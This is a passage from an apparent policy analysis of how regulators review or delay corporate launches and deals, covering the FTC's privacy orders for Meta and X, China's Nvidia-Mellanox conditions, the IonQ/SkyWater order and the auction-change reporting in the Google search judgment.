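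The order required the first assessment by June 2021 and the second, covering two years, by June 2023. The FTC acted on 3 May 2023, before the second was due, so it was probably relying on the first, which covered only 180 days of a new programme and had been due nearly two years earlier. A prompt review can have little effect if the agency that receives it takes that long to respond.

The FTC also alleged that between 2017 and 2019, coding errors in Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children, let children communicate with people their parents had not approved. The agency considered this a breach of the federal law on children's online privacy. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Meta replied that it had quickly found and fixed the errors and had voluntarily told the FTC and users. The errors predate the 2020 order, so they are not evidence that its pre-launch reviews failed. At most,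 they show why a product aimed at children belongs on the list of material risks.

### The proposed ban on launches

Based on these accusations, the FTC issued an order to show cause, a formal demand that a company explain why the agency should not change an existing order. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2023) summarised the proposed terms, which would apply to all of Meta's services, including Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta could no longer make money from the data of users under 18, even after they became adults, and it could not launch a new or modified product, feature or service without the assessor's written confirmation.

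The assessor would have to certify that the privacy programme as a whole, rather than each product, complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. A single favourable certificate would allow all the waiting products to launch, which fits Randolph's later description of the measure as a temporary pause.

The proposal would have moved Meta from the weakest of the four kinds of clause to the strongest, while keeping much the same trigger. Meta could no longer have launched a product without hearing from the assessor, which it can do under the 2020 order.

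The FTC arguably had reason to focus on the programme. When a company reviews its own products, a favourable review means little if the programme that produced it is unsound. TRT World's *Meta seeks to block US regulator’s proposed privacy settlement alterations* quoted Samuel Levine, who directed the agency's consumer protection bureau, as saying that Facebook had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises". On this view, the company should no longer have the benefit of the doubt after two orders.

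The proposal was also broad. A material weakness in how Meta monitored app developers would have held up an unrelated change to Instagram. If the ban covered every modification, as the wording suggests, it could have delayed changes that improved privacy. In a commentary that LexBlog republished, Kelley Drye called the provision extraordinary and wrote that it would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

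It would have been odd for the assessor, a firm that Meta hires, to decide whether Meta could launch products. The existing order tells the assessor to identify *any* gaps or weaknesses, and a programme covering several of the world's largest apps will nearly always have some. Meta's whole launch schedule would therefore have depended largely on whether the assessor called a gap material. If the assessor had needed as long as the order allowed for the first assessment, with 180 days of observation followed by 60 days to finish the report, Meta's launches would have stopped for eight months.

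The choice of reviewer matters more as the reviewer's power grows. A separate settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to children and teenagers, which a court approved in August 2026, handles this choice a little differently. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the independent auditor together, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026). The auditor will publish summaries of its findings and examine Meta's plans for correcting material failures.

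FTC Commissioner Bedoya (2023) questioned whether the 2023 package's restrictions on young people's data were connected closely enough to the alleged violations. He cited the rule that courts leave an FTC remedy in place unless it has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices. The launch ban might have passed that test more easily than the data restrictions because it directly addressed weaknesses in the programme, although a court could still have found it disproportionate.

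### Can the FTC change the order by itself?

Meta's main objection was that the FTC lacked the power to make the change. In its *Order to Show Cause*, the agency relied on section 5(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it modify an order when changed facts or law, or the public interest, require it. Meta answered that section 5(b) did not allow the agency to modify a consent order without the company's agreement, that it did not cover court-approved orders, and that the FTC was misusing the section as a means of enforcement.

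On 31 May 2023 Meta asked Judge Kelly to stop the proceeding. He refused that November, ruling that the court had ordered only the short document and had no jurisdiction over the attached FTC terms. Bloomberg's *Judge Denies Meta Bid to Force FTC Into Court Over Privacy Deal* (2023) quoted him as writing that the parties were sophisticated and could have arranged things differently. Meta appealed and, two days after the ruling, filed a second lawsuit arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional because the agency acted as both prosecutor and judge.

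In January 2024 the commissioners decided that they had the power to modify consent orders, subject to the appeal already under way. In March the appeals court refused to halt the proceeding during the appeal. It reasoned that an FTC hearing would not do Meta irreparable harm, since the company could challenge the outcome in court afterwards, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*. Two days later Judge Randolph Moss refused an injunction in the constitutional case. He found that Meta was asking him to treat binding Supreme Court precedents as obsolete, The Record reported. He also thought that, if the FTC was right about the risk to consumers, the public interest favoured letting it continue, according to Fortune (2024). The appeals court rejected an emergency request in that case on 29 March.

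The commissioners heard the parties in November 2024. In the 2012 settlement, Facebook had accepted that the FTC could later modify the order, and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya asked why that consent should not still apply. Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, replied that the 2020 order had replaced the earlier one and contained no such statement, and that the omission must have been deliberate, according to the FTC's transcript (2024).

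The text of the 2020 order does not settle whether section 5(b) applies to it. The order allows Facebook to seek modification under section 5(b) in two places, once for the rules on sharing users' restricted information and once for those on deleting data. The FTC can argue that these provisions show the parties expected section 5(b) to apply. Meta can argue that the parties mentioned it only for two narrow topics and only for requests by the company.

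In May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly's decision, concluding that the attached terms were part of the court's order. It found the documents themselves ambiguous. The attachment carried the FTC's heading and took effect when the agency published it, but its first page stated that "this Court" had jurisdiction. Randolph, writing for all three judges, relied mainly on Kelly's 2020 opinion approving the settlement. In it, Kelly had praised the order's precise obligations and specific deadlines, which appeared only in the attachment. He had also warned that he would impose a harsher penalty if Facebook went on violating the attached terms.

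If the attached terms are part of the court's order, launching a product without a pre-launch privacy review violates that order, and Kelly has jurisdiction to enforce the review requirement. But the appeals court did not decide whether the FTC may change those terms, and sent that question back to Kelly.

He put the case on hold in August 2025 and reopened it in December, and the parties filed new briefs between February and May 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). Meta argued that an agency may not modify a federal court's final judgment, and that letting the FTC proceed would deprive it of the forum it had bargained for. The government replied that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders, subject to later review by an appeals court, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed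 attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The constitutional case had been on hold since June 2025.

On 12 November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told Judge Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the launch ban, Meta was still releasing products under the 2020 terms. If Kelly sides with the government, the commissioners can resume their proceeding and could impose the ban by their own vote, subject to appeal. If he sides with Meta, the FTC would probably have to persuade him to change the order.

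## Twitter's 2022 order and X's petition to end it

The FTC's 2022 order requires Twitter, now X Corp., to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch, much as the Facebook order does. Elon Musk bought Twitter five months after the FTC issued it. Within two weeks of the purchase, he launched a paid product as the executives in charge of privacy and security were resigning. X has since asked the FTC to end the order.

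The 2022 order arose from a fairly narrow offence. From 2013 to 2019 Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and its advertising system matched those details against advertisers' customer lists. Twitter disclosed this itself in October 2019. A 2011 order already barred the company from misleading users about privacy, so in 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty and accepted stricter terms.

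### What X must review

Part V.E of the FTC's order applies to any new or modified product, service or practice that handles personal information. If X finds no material risk, a short note describing the product and explaining why is enough. If it does find one, it must write a Privacy Review covering 14 items:

- Four describe the data: how the product will handle it and for how long, what types it involves, the setting in which users hand it over, and which third parties will get it.
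- Five concern users' choices: the notice they will receive, how they consent, the privacy controls they will have, why X considers the notice and consent sufficient, and any change to the way privacy options appear on screen, with the results of any tests X ran on the new design.
- Three concern risk: the material risks, the safeguards against them, and any other safeguards X did not adopt, with its reasons.
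- The last two are the limits on how X may use the data and the decision that the reviewers reached.

Facebook's equivalent has five parts and does not require design tests or limits on use. Those limits are the part of X's review most likely to prevent a repeat of the original offence. If X asks for a phone number to text a login code, for example, the review must identify the limits on use that follow from that context, from what X told the user and from what the user agreed to. Another clause requires X to enforce those limits by training staff, having employees sign undertakings, and making a senior officer, or a team of at most five, responsible for decisions about the data.

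X would owe a new review before an engineer later connected the phone numbers to the advertising system, even though users might notice nothing and X could argue that it had launched no product. The order treats any new *method* of collecting, using, disclosing or deleting the data as a new or modified product.

The order also leaves X more room to decide what counts as a "material risk," because it does not define the term and, unlike Facebook's order, gives no examples. X could decide that a product aimed at minors needs only the short note, whereas Facebook would have to write the full report.

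Outsiders also see less under Twitter's order than under Facebook's. Facebook's assessor receives every full report within months, but X's assessor has no right to them between assessments. The FTC can demand a review from X, as it can from Meta, and X must supply it within 14 days. X's board, which consisted of Musk alone after the takeover, must receive the written privacy programme and any evaluations of it every quarter.

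### The launch of Twitter Blue

Twitter had given free blue check marks to accounts whose identity it had verified. On 9 November 2022 it began selling the mark as part of a new version of its Twitter Blue subscription, which cost $7.99 a month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2022 | The FTC issues the order |
| 27 October 2022 | Musk takes control of Twitter |
| 9 November 2022 | The new Twitter Blue launches; the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resign |
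| 10 November 2022 | The chief privacy officer resigns |
| 11 November 2022 | Twitter suspends sign-ups after a wave of impersonation |
| 22 November 2022 | Last day for the order's privacy and security programme to be in place |
| 12 December 2022 | Twitter Blue relaunches |
| Early August 2023 | Last day for the FTC to receive the assessor's first report |

In July 2023 X asked a federal court in San Francisco to end or modify the order and to protect Musk from having to testify. The Justice Department opposed the request that September. It cited former employees who had testified that the company launched Twitter Blue too quickly to follow its usual security and privacy review.

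That testimony came from people who had left the company, and the court never tested it. It also concerned Twitter's own procedure, which may have been stricter than the order required, so a hurried assessment that skipped some of the usual steps might still have counted as "an assessment of the risks".

X had another possible defence for the November launch. The order gave the company 180 days to put the programme in place, including the review. The launch came 13 days before that period ended, so the new review duty may not yet have been binding. The December relaunch came after the deadline, when a review was clearly due.

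X mostly argued that the FTC had overreached and shown bias in its investigation. In November 2023 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson denied its request because the order was the FTC's and he had no authority to rewrite it. He did not decide whether Twitter had done the review. X Corp. claims in its 2026 petition that it has never violated the order or come close to doing so, but the petition's public text does not mention Twitter Blue.

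The same petition contains evidence that the company had few people left to review the launch or slow it down. X lists the departures of its privacy, security and compliance chiefs to show that it is no longer the company that broke the rules. It also quotes testimony from David Roque of Ernst & Young (EY), the assessor at the time, that the whole internal audit team and the compliance functions were gone.

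Even a careful privacy review might not have caught the impersonation that made the launch notorious. Pranksters bought check marks and posed as well-known companies, and one posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced free insulin. The order requires X to assess only risks to personal data, and the impersonation did not expose any.

The first assessment period ran to 25 May 2023. The assessor's report could therefore reach the FTC almost nine months after the November launch.

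### What X argues, and which parts of the order it concerns

X petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026 to set the order aside or, failing that, to end it by 31 December 2026. X has to meet the test in section 5(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC invoked to toughen Meta's order.

Most of the petition concerns parts of the order other than the review before launch.

| X's argument | What it mainly concerns | Relevance to pre-launch review |
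|---|---|---|
| Compliance has cost nearly $17 million | Lawyers, assessors and answers to FTC demands | Slight, since X gives no separate figure |
| The assessor found no material noncompliance | The whole privacy and security programme | Some, since the programme includes the reviews |
| EU law already requires similar assessments | The reviews | Direct |
| The order slows AI work | The whole order, including the reviews | Partly direct |
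| The FTC put pressure on EY | The assessor | Indirect |
| The FTC demanded information about journalists | The agency's power to demand answers | Disputed |
| The company has new owners, and a court has rejected similar claims | Whether any order is still justified | None in particular |

The cost figures come from a declaration by Joshua Harris, X's head of privacy. X spent about $15.6 million on legal and auditor fees and about 13,000 staff hours, which he values at $1 million. Fees make up 94% of the total. Over four years, the hours equal the work of fewer than two full-time employees. Harris says the hours include work on risk assessments, but he may not have counted the time product teams spent describing their features to reviewers. He does not say how many products X reviewed or how long any of them waited.

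X also claims to have answered more than 200 demand letters from the FTC. Elsewhere in the petition, it describes these as 200 *demands* and says a new letter came about every two weeks, so the number of letters is probably much smaller.

The critics point out that the cost is small for a company of X's size. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter in which he and two other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, put the cost at about $4.25 million a year and compared it with the $44 billion valuation at which Musk bought Twitter. In a joint comment posted by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads (2026), fifteen consumer and digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), calculated that the total was about 11% of the original penalty. These comparisons show that X can afford the order, but they don't show that its benefits justify the cost.

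The assessor's findings support X, with some limits. FTI Consulting, which replaced EY after EY resigned in early 2023, examined the two years to 25 May 2025. According to X, FTI found that the company had "implemented and maintained" the required programme and that its risk assessments met the order's terms. But X asked the FTC to keep the whole report confidential, so outsiders cannot check the quotations or see whether FTI found weaknesses that it did not consider material. The period covered by the quoted findings also began six months after Twitter Blue launched. FTI assessed the first year as well, but X quotes nothing from that report about the launch.

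### Overlap with European law

In a footnote, X says the order's privacy reviews duplicate data protection impact assessments under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The two overlap because both require a company to examine the risks to personal data before using the data in a new way. If X launches the same feature in Europe and the United States, much of one document could serve for the other.

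The GDPR, however, requires an assessment only when a company's plans are likely to create a high risk to people, whereas X's order requires at least a short assessment of every new or modified product that handles personal information. The order also requires information that the GDPR does not list, such as rejected safeguards and the results of design tests. A feature that X launched only in the United States might need no European assessment.

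European law requires a company to consult the data protection regulator before going ahead if an assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more weeks for complicated cases, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. X's order has no such review period, however serious the risk.

The coalition answers that general laws do not provide the order's FTC-approved assessor or its direct reporting to the agency. It also notes that Ireland's data protection regulator has opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train Grok, the AI model developed by X's affiliate xAI. The inquiry shows that the regulator doubts X's compliance, but also that Europe has its own regulators to enforce its laws.

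X's claim that the order duplicates European requirements weakens its claim that the order is a heavy burden. If X has to do nearly all of this work for Europe anyway, the order's reviews cost it little extra, and ending them would save little. The replies could have pressed this point harder. Duplication is a better argument against the assessor, whose fees are an additional expense.

### The claim that reviews slow AI work

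X argues that the order takes engineers away from AI and introduces "friction" into product development. Its examples are documenting privacy reviews, preparing for assessments and answering the FTC's letters. This argument is the petition's most direct complaint about reviewing products before launch, but X offers little evidence for it. In the public text, X does not name any product that a review delayed or stopped.

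X also relies on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency has since set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. But X describes that order as a ban on the service, and the 2022 order does not stop X from offering anything. Kelley Drye still agreed with X that consent orders can divert resources from AI.

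The coalition and the senators argue instead that X's AI work calls for more oversight. The coalition says an AI developer has more reason to collect personal data, and the senators say X's AI products are already causing serious harm. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported that Grok was still training on American users' posts by default. If so, the order has not prevented one of the main uses an AI developer would have for X's data.

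### Pressure on the assessor and the journalists' files

Roque testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the outcome of EY's work before it started. He said FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out and told it they would follow up "very significantly" if the report lacked certain findings. An agency can reasonably insist on thorough testing, but if staff also told an independent assessor what to find, that would undermine the reason for having one.

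None of this concerned a particular launch, and X's assessor cannot delay one. The testimony would matter much more under the launch ban that the FTC proposed for Meta in 2023, because an agency able to influence the assessor could also influence the company's whole release schedule.

X's other example dates from December 2022. After Musk invited several journalists to examine Twitter's internal records on content moderation, FTC staff demanded the names of everyone given access, along with why and how they got it. X considers this an attack on free speech. Thirteen states led by Iowa agree that the FTC "weaponized" the order, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) also supported X in a comment, stressing that government should not use its coercive power to suppress speech.

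The coalition replies that the questions followed directly from the review duty, because a Privacy Review must identify any third party that receives personal data. This is partly convincing, since giving outsiders access to systems that hold users' data is a new practice, and the order required X to assess it first. But the FTC asked about access to any internal documents, including those without user data.

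The coalition also cites the FTC's 2024 report to Congress on the episode. According to the agency, Musk directed employees to do things that would have violated the order, and longtime security staff stepped in with safeguards. By that account, X did come close to violating the order. The account also suggests that a review depends on employees who are willing to object, whatever the written procedure.

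### The "new company" argument

X contends that its new owner, management and workforce make it a different company. Budington (2026) replied in the Electronic Frontier Foundation post *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* that a change of name should not release X from its privacy duties. The order binds Twitter's "successors and assigns", so its wording counts against X's argument.

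X's main precedent also looks weak. X cites a 1995 decision in which the FTC set aside an order against the comics publisher that became DC Comics. X's order is four years old, whereas the coalition says the FTC set aside the comics order because it was 35 years old and agency policy was to retire competition orders after 20 years.

X also relies on a January 2026 ruling by a California appeals court that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. The state's supreme court has agreed to review the case, but only on whether the plaintiffs had the right to sue. The coalition objects that the FTC's test is different and depends on whether Twitter misled users when it asked for their phone numbers. Even if X is right, its argument undermines only the original accusation, not the usefulness of reviewing new products.

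### Does the order cover Grok?

The order predates Grok and does not mention AI. Whether a Grok feature needs a review depends on which company makes the change and which data it involves.

The review duty binds X and any business that X controls. The senators describe xAI as X's parent company. If so, xAI controls X, and the order would not automatically bind xAI when it develops Grok. It would still bind X whenever X adds Grok to its platform or gives xAI access to its users' data. If X transferred the platform to xAI, the order would probably bind xAI as a successor.

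The definition of personal information also excludes anything that "a User intends to make public" through X's services, so public posts are probably outside the review. However, the coalition's main complaint about Grok's training is that X used hundreds of millions of posts without users' explicit consent. Users could argue that they meant people to read their posts, not a company to train a model on them, but the exclusion depends only on whether they intended to publish.

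| Change | Does X owe a review? |
|---|---|
| X lets xAI train Grok on public posts | Probably not, unless it adds private details such as IP addresses |
| X lets xAI train Grok on private messages | Yes, because this is a new use of personal information |
| X stores users' private questions to Grok alongside their account details | Yes |
| X switches the same feature to a more capable model and handles data as before | Yes, but a short note would probably be enough |
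| xAI offers Grok on its own website without using X's data | Probably not |

The replies also mention the sexualised images of women and children that Grok generated, which led to investigations by 35 state attorneys general. If Grok altered a photo that someone had posted publicly, the exclusion would probably apply to the photo. X would have to review an image tool that stored privately uploaded pictures, but, as with Meta, the review would cover only privacy, not the images people could make with the tool.

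### The pending decision

The FTC took comments until 2 July 2026 and said it would then vote. It received nearly 80 comments, according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026). Former Attorney General Bill Barr complained that the agency had weaponized its privacy enforcement against Twitter. Former FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra opposed the petition, calling it a "pardon" that would expose users to more fraud and abuse (Konnath, *FTC Must Deny Musk 'Pardon' For X's Violations, Chopra Says*, 2026).

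TechFreedom, a technology policy group, took a position between the two. It thinks the FTC's procedures give the agency too much leverage over companies that settle, but it wants the FTC to write general rules for consent orders before changing this one. Kelley Drye suggested separate expiry dates for individual provisions. Although X has not asked for this, the FTC could use that idea to end X's outside assessments, which account for much of the expense, while keeping the reviews before launch.

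The FTC appears not to have decided on X's petition by early December 2026. The FTC Act gives it 120 days to answer such a petition, and that deadline would have passed on 12 September unless X agreed to an extension. The Act does not treat a failure to answer as approval, so the order stays in force while the petition is pending. It would also stay in force if the FTC's only two members disagreed.

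The current assessment period began on 26 May 2025 and runs until May 2027, with the report due that July. X wants to avoid preparing for that assessment. If the order ended in December 2026, as X proposes, no FTC-approved assessor would have to examine the reviews of anything X had launched in the previous 19 months.

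## Merger conditions and the Google search judgment: notice of new products, acquisitions and auction changes

The FTC's orders against Facebook and Twitter make each company examine its own products. Merger conditions and competition judgments more often require a company to notify others, such as a rival, an agency or a committee working for a court, about a change. The trigger may be a new product, another acquisition or a change to an existing service. US law has a standard timetable for delaying an acquisition while officials review it, but none for new products or changes to existing services.

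### New products: China's conditions on Nvidia and Mellanox

Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that data centres use to train and run AI models. In March 2019 it agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that connects servers. Several countries had to approve the deal. China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), approved it last, in April 2020, and imposed seven conditions, Caixin Global (2020) reported.

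A rival GPU maker needs its chips to work with Mellanox's network cards, and a rival network firm needs its equipment to work with Nvidia's GPUs. After the merger, Nvidia could have given its own engineers the details of the next network card and withheld them from rivals until the card went on sale. Netscape had suffered a similar delay in getting technical details of Windows 95.

Most of the published conditions apply whether or not Nvidia releases a new product. According to *Nvidia/Mellanox*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, Nvidia must not tie the two companies' products together, must keep supplying them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and must keep them working with other suppliers' equipment. It must also make the software in Mellanox's devices open source, according to Yicai Global's *China Signs Off on Nvidia’s USD6.9 Billion Mellanox Deal*.

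Press reports also said that rivals had to receive information about a new product within 90 days of Nvidia getting it. SAMR kept two of the seven conditions confidential, which Akin Gump called a first for the regulator, so rivals cannot check the full list of Nvidia's obligations to them.

If the reports are right, rival GPU makers must receive the specifications of a new Mellanox card within 90 days of Nvidia receiving them. If Mellanox gave them to Nvidia on 1 March, for example, a rival would have to receive them by 30 May. The rival would then have at least three months to adapt its chips if the card went on sale in September, but if it went on sale in April, the rival might not learn the details until a month later. Unlike Microsoft under its judgment, Nvidia could not postpone the deadline by avoiding a large public test. However, a rival would struggle to show when the 90 days had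 started, because one team passing specifications to another leaves no public trace.

SAMR can check compliance itself or through a trustee. The reported clause does not let it delay a product, so it can only investigate and penalize afterwards. SAMR opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* reports that in September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the Mellanox conditions and therefore competition law, and said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties.

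This is weak evidence about whether the new-product duty works. SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken. US export controls have stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China since 2022, and the conditions oblige it to keep supplying Chinese customers, so the finding may concern supply. Politics may also have played a part. SAMR opened the case a week after the United States tightened those controls and announced its finding while the two governments were holding trade talks. More than five years, or several generations of GPU, passed between the approval and the preliminary finding.

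A 2011 settlement in the United States dealt with the same worry by giving rivals access to the product itself. Google was buying ITA Software, whose QPX program let travel websites search for flights and fares, and the Justice Department feared that Google would keep the program for its own flight search. The judgment required Google, for five years, to license QPX to travel sites on commercially reasonable terms and to keep funding its development at about the level ITA had. Google also had to finish InstaSearch, a faster product ITA was still developing, and offer it to the sites.

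Mellanox's rivals needed information early because they had to build equipment that worked with its cards, whereas travel sites only needed Google to keep selling them a competitive product. Google therefore had no duty to warn anyone before each improvement, and an outsider could check its development spending once a year. But spending is a crude measure, because a company can spend the agreed sum and still direct the work towards the features its own service needs most.

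### Another acquisition: how a prior-notice clause works

A merger condition may also require the company to give notice of later acquisitions. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act already requires notice of large mergers, but its threshold was about $134 million in 2026, so a company could buy several small competitors without reaching it. A prior-notice clause covers these smaller deals for one company and one kind of target. The FTC usually has them follow the same timetable that the Act sets for large mergers.

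Suppose an order requires a chipmaker to give notice before it buys another foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The chipmaker then agrees to buy one for $40 million.

1. The chipmaker checks the order, which identifies the deal by the target's business. The price does not matter.
2. On 1 March it sends the FTC the standard merger form.
3. The 30-day waiting period runs until 31 March. Meanwhile FTC staff read the chipmaker's papers and telephone the foundry's customers.
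4. If the staff see no problem, the agency can end the period early or let it run out. Either way the chipmaker may go ahead.
5. If they have doubts, they must send a second request by 31 March. If the chipmaker finishes supplying the documents on 30 June, it must wait until 30 July.
6. Before that date, the commissioners decide whether to accept a settlement, ask a court to stop the purchase or do nothing.

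How long a second request takes depends on how much the agency asks for and how quickly the company chooses to answer. Answering often takes months.

Under prior approval, the chipmaker would apply on 1 March and wait for a majority of commissioners to vote yes, with no deadline for the vote. That wait could easily end a $40 million purchase, since the seller may prefer a buyer who can pay next month. The FTC gave up routine use of prior approval in 1995 and returned to it in 2021. Prior approval is the better tool if the agency expects a company to keep trying deals that the agency would otherwise have to fight one by one, but it is excessive if most of the deals would be harmless.

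### The order that IonQ never had to follow

The draft order for IonQ's purchase of SkyWater contained a prior-notice clause of this kind. SkyWater makes chips for IonQ and for other companies trying to build quantum computers. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, warned that IonQ could delay or refuse to make its rivals' chips, and could see the confidential designs those rivals had given SkyWater. He expected both dangers to fade over several years, because the rivals could move to other foundries and the government was funding two new ones.

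The order would have protected the rivals while they moved to other foundries. Besides banning discrimination and appointing a monitor, it would have kept key employees from working on both IonQ's projects and its rivals' projects, required the merged firm to help any customer that wanted to switch, and let customers take disputes to arbitration. The merged firm would also have had to give notice if it tried to buy another foundry within a set period. That trigger suited the problem well because the plan depended on rivals having other foundries available.

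Semafor reported that only two of the FTC's five seats were filled, because President Trump had fired the two Democratic members in 2025 and a Republican had then left. It also reported that the Pentagon had pressed for restrictions on the deal. According to Mondaq's summary, Meador opposed the order because IonQ's rivals had other suppliers and the share of the market IonQ could close off was well below the legal thresholds. WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026) explained that the tied vote could not authorise a lawsuit either, so the FTC ended the waiting period early, about six months after the companies announced the deal.

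The FTC was in a weak position because of the tie and because both commissioners thought suing to block the merger would be a mistake. Ferguson considered a complete ban excessive and doubted the agency would win. A merger between a supplier and its customer is hard to challenge in court, and the government had lost four of the five such cases it had brought since 2017, partly because judges gave weight to promises the merging companies had made voluntarily. A waiting period gives an agency time, but the company has less reason to make concessions if it doubts a lawsuit will follow.

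Even so, IonQ had agreed to the conditions. Ferguson's account does not explain why, but the obvious reasons are to avoid further delay and the risk of a lawsuit, and IonQ could not have been sure how either commissioner would vote. The waiting period therefore probably did lead IonQ to accept the conditions, even though the tied vote kept the FTC from adopting them. If IonQ now buys a $40 million foundry, it does not have to tell the FTC in advance. The agency could still challenge the purchase later, but it would have to learn of it from the news or a complaint.

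The problem goes beyond this deal. President Trump has nominated a third commissioner, but according to Mondaq, the Senate did not seem close to confirming anyone. Even a full commission can tie if a member steps aside. The FTC split 2–2 after investigating Microsoft for years, and the Justice Department brought its case against the company in 1998.

### Changes to Google's ad auctions

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements shown beside search results. It did so mainly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Mehta chose the remedies on 2 September 2025 and entered the final judgment on 5 December. The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years.

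One remedy concerns Google's advertising auctions, which the company alters constantly. When someone searches for flowers, Google runs an auction among florists to decide whose advertisements appear and what each florist pays for a click. Suppose a florist bids $5 but needs to pay only $2 to beat the runner-up. If Google changes its formula so that the runner-up's bid counts for 10% more, the florist pays $2.20 for the same click, though nothing on the screen has changed. Real auctions also take account of the advertisement's quality, which makes the cause of a price rise even harder to spot.

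Google's own surveys showed that advertisers noticed rising prices but did not realise that Google was responsible, according to PPC Land's report on the September decision. Few left, and the profits helped pay for the next round of default contracts. If advertisers knew about the changes, they could move some of their money elsewhere or at least complain to Google.

Under the judgment, Google must periodically report changes to the auction to the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and the states) and to a technical committee of five experts. For each change, it must supply either its public announcement or an explanation of why none is necessary. The judgment leaves the plaintiffs to propose which changes count, how often Google reports, and how to protect its trade secrets, subject to Mehta's approval.

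So Google reports these events on a schedule rather than as they happen. If Mehta chose quarterly reports, the committee could learn in April about a change Google had made on 2 January, after the florist had paid the higher price for three months. The plaintiffs may challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate, but this provision does not let them challenge the price rise itself or make Google reverse it.

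The judgment also exempts experiments. Google tests auction changes on part of its traffic and has to report a change only if it adopts it after the test. This is sensible for brief tests, since reporting all of them would overwhelm the committee. But the judgment doesn't limit how long an experiment can last or how much traffic it can include, so Google could charge a higher price on a third of its searches for a year and argue that it had not yet changed anything. The plaintiffs could try to fix this in their proposal by counting a long or large test as a change.

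### A committee that took a year to set up

The reporting cannot start until the committee is ready to advise on it. Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but they spent weeks negotiating their contracts and started work in earnest only on 30 March. By early May the plaintiffs had briefed them on the auction remedy but had not submitted a proposal, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The committee also needed access to Google's algorithms, and the two sides were still discussing the terms, although Google had sent its first draft of an access agreement in mid-April.

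In August they were still negotiating the terms for the committee's staff, including where staff could work afterwards. The judgment bars members and staff from working for Google or a competitor for a year after they leave. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposed a list of 11 companies that would count as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The rule protects the committee's independence, but it also rules out many of the companies most likely to hire an expert in search or AI.

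Mehta made the judgment six years long partly because he expected the setup to take about a year. By the end of October 2026, he was increasingly concerned about how long the preparations were taking, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). That same week, Google had complained that the plaintiffs' proposals for carrying out the remedies went beyond what he had ordered (Dreid, 2026, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

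On paper, the committee is stronger than the one that supervised Microsoft. It can read Google's source code, interview its staff and demand documents. It must report to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, and immediately if it suspects a breach of the judgment or an attempt to evade it. A judge may consider its reports as evidence when the plaintiffs try to enforce the judgment. The Microsoft committee's findings could not be used in enforcement hearings. If the plaintiffs discover a breach after the judgment has expired, they have four years to sue and can ask for at least four more years of supervision.

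### A two-week hold on contract terms

One clause in the judgment can delay a change Google wants to make. Google must let approved rivals ("Qualified Competitors") show advertisements that it supplies. If Google wants to add terms to its contracts with them, for instance to prevent misuse of the advertisements, it must notify the committee and the plaintiffs and allow a reasonable time for objections.

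Suppose Google gives notice on 1 June, and the plaintiffs object and go to court on 11 June. Google may add the term on 25 June unless Mehta takes up the dispute, in which case it must wait for his order. A similar rule applies when Google wants to act against a rival it believes has broken one of these advertising contracts. If the contract covers search results instead, Google can act at once and tell the committee at the same time.

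The hold starts only if the plaintiffs object and file, so in most cases Google would lose little time, and it can ask for a faster ruling. The clause also protects the plaintiffs if the judge is slow, but only for two weeks. Its main gap is that the judgment does not say how many days are "reasonable" for an objection, so the two sides are left to argue about that during a dispute.

To remain eligible for Google's data, rivals must prove every year that they still meet the conditions. The plaintiffs wanted to replace this requirement with audits whenever suspicion arose. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta refused because "audits are conducted in hindsight, not with foresight" and the damage might already be done. The same objection applies equally to learning of auction changes from a periodic report. The two cases may differ because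 nobody could recover users' search data if a rival leaked it, whereas Google can reverse an auction change and, in principle, refund advertisers.

### New AI products and AI investments

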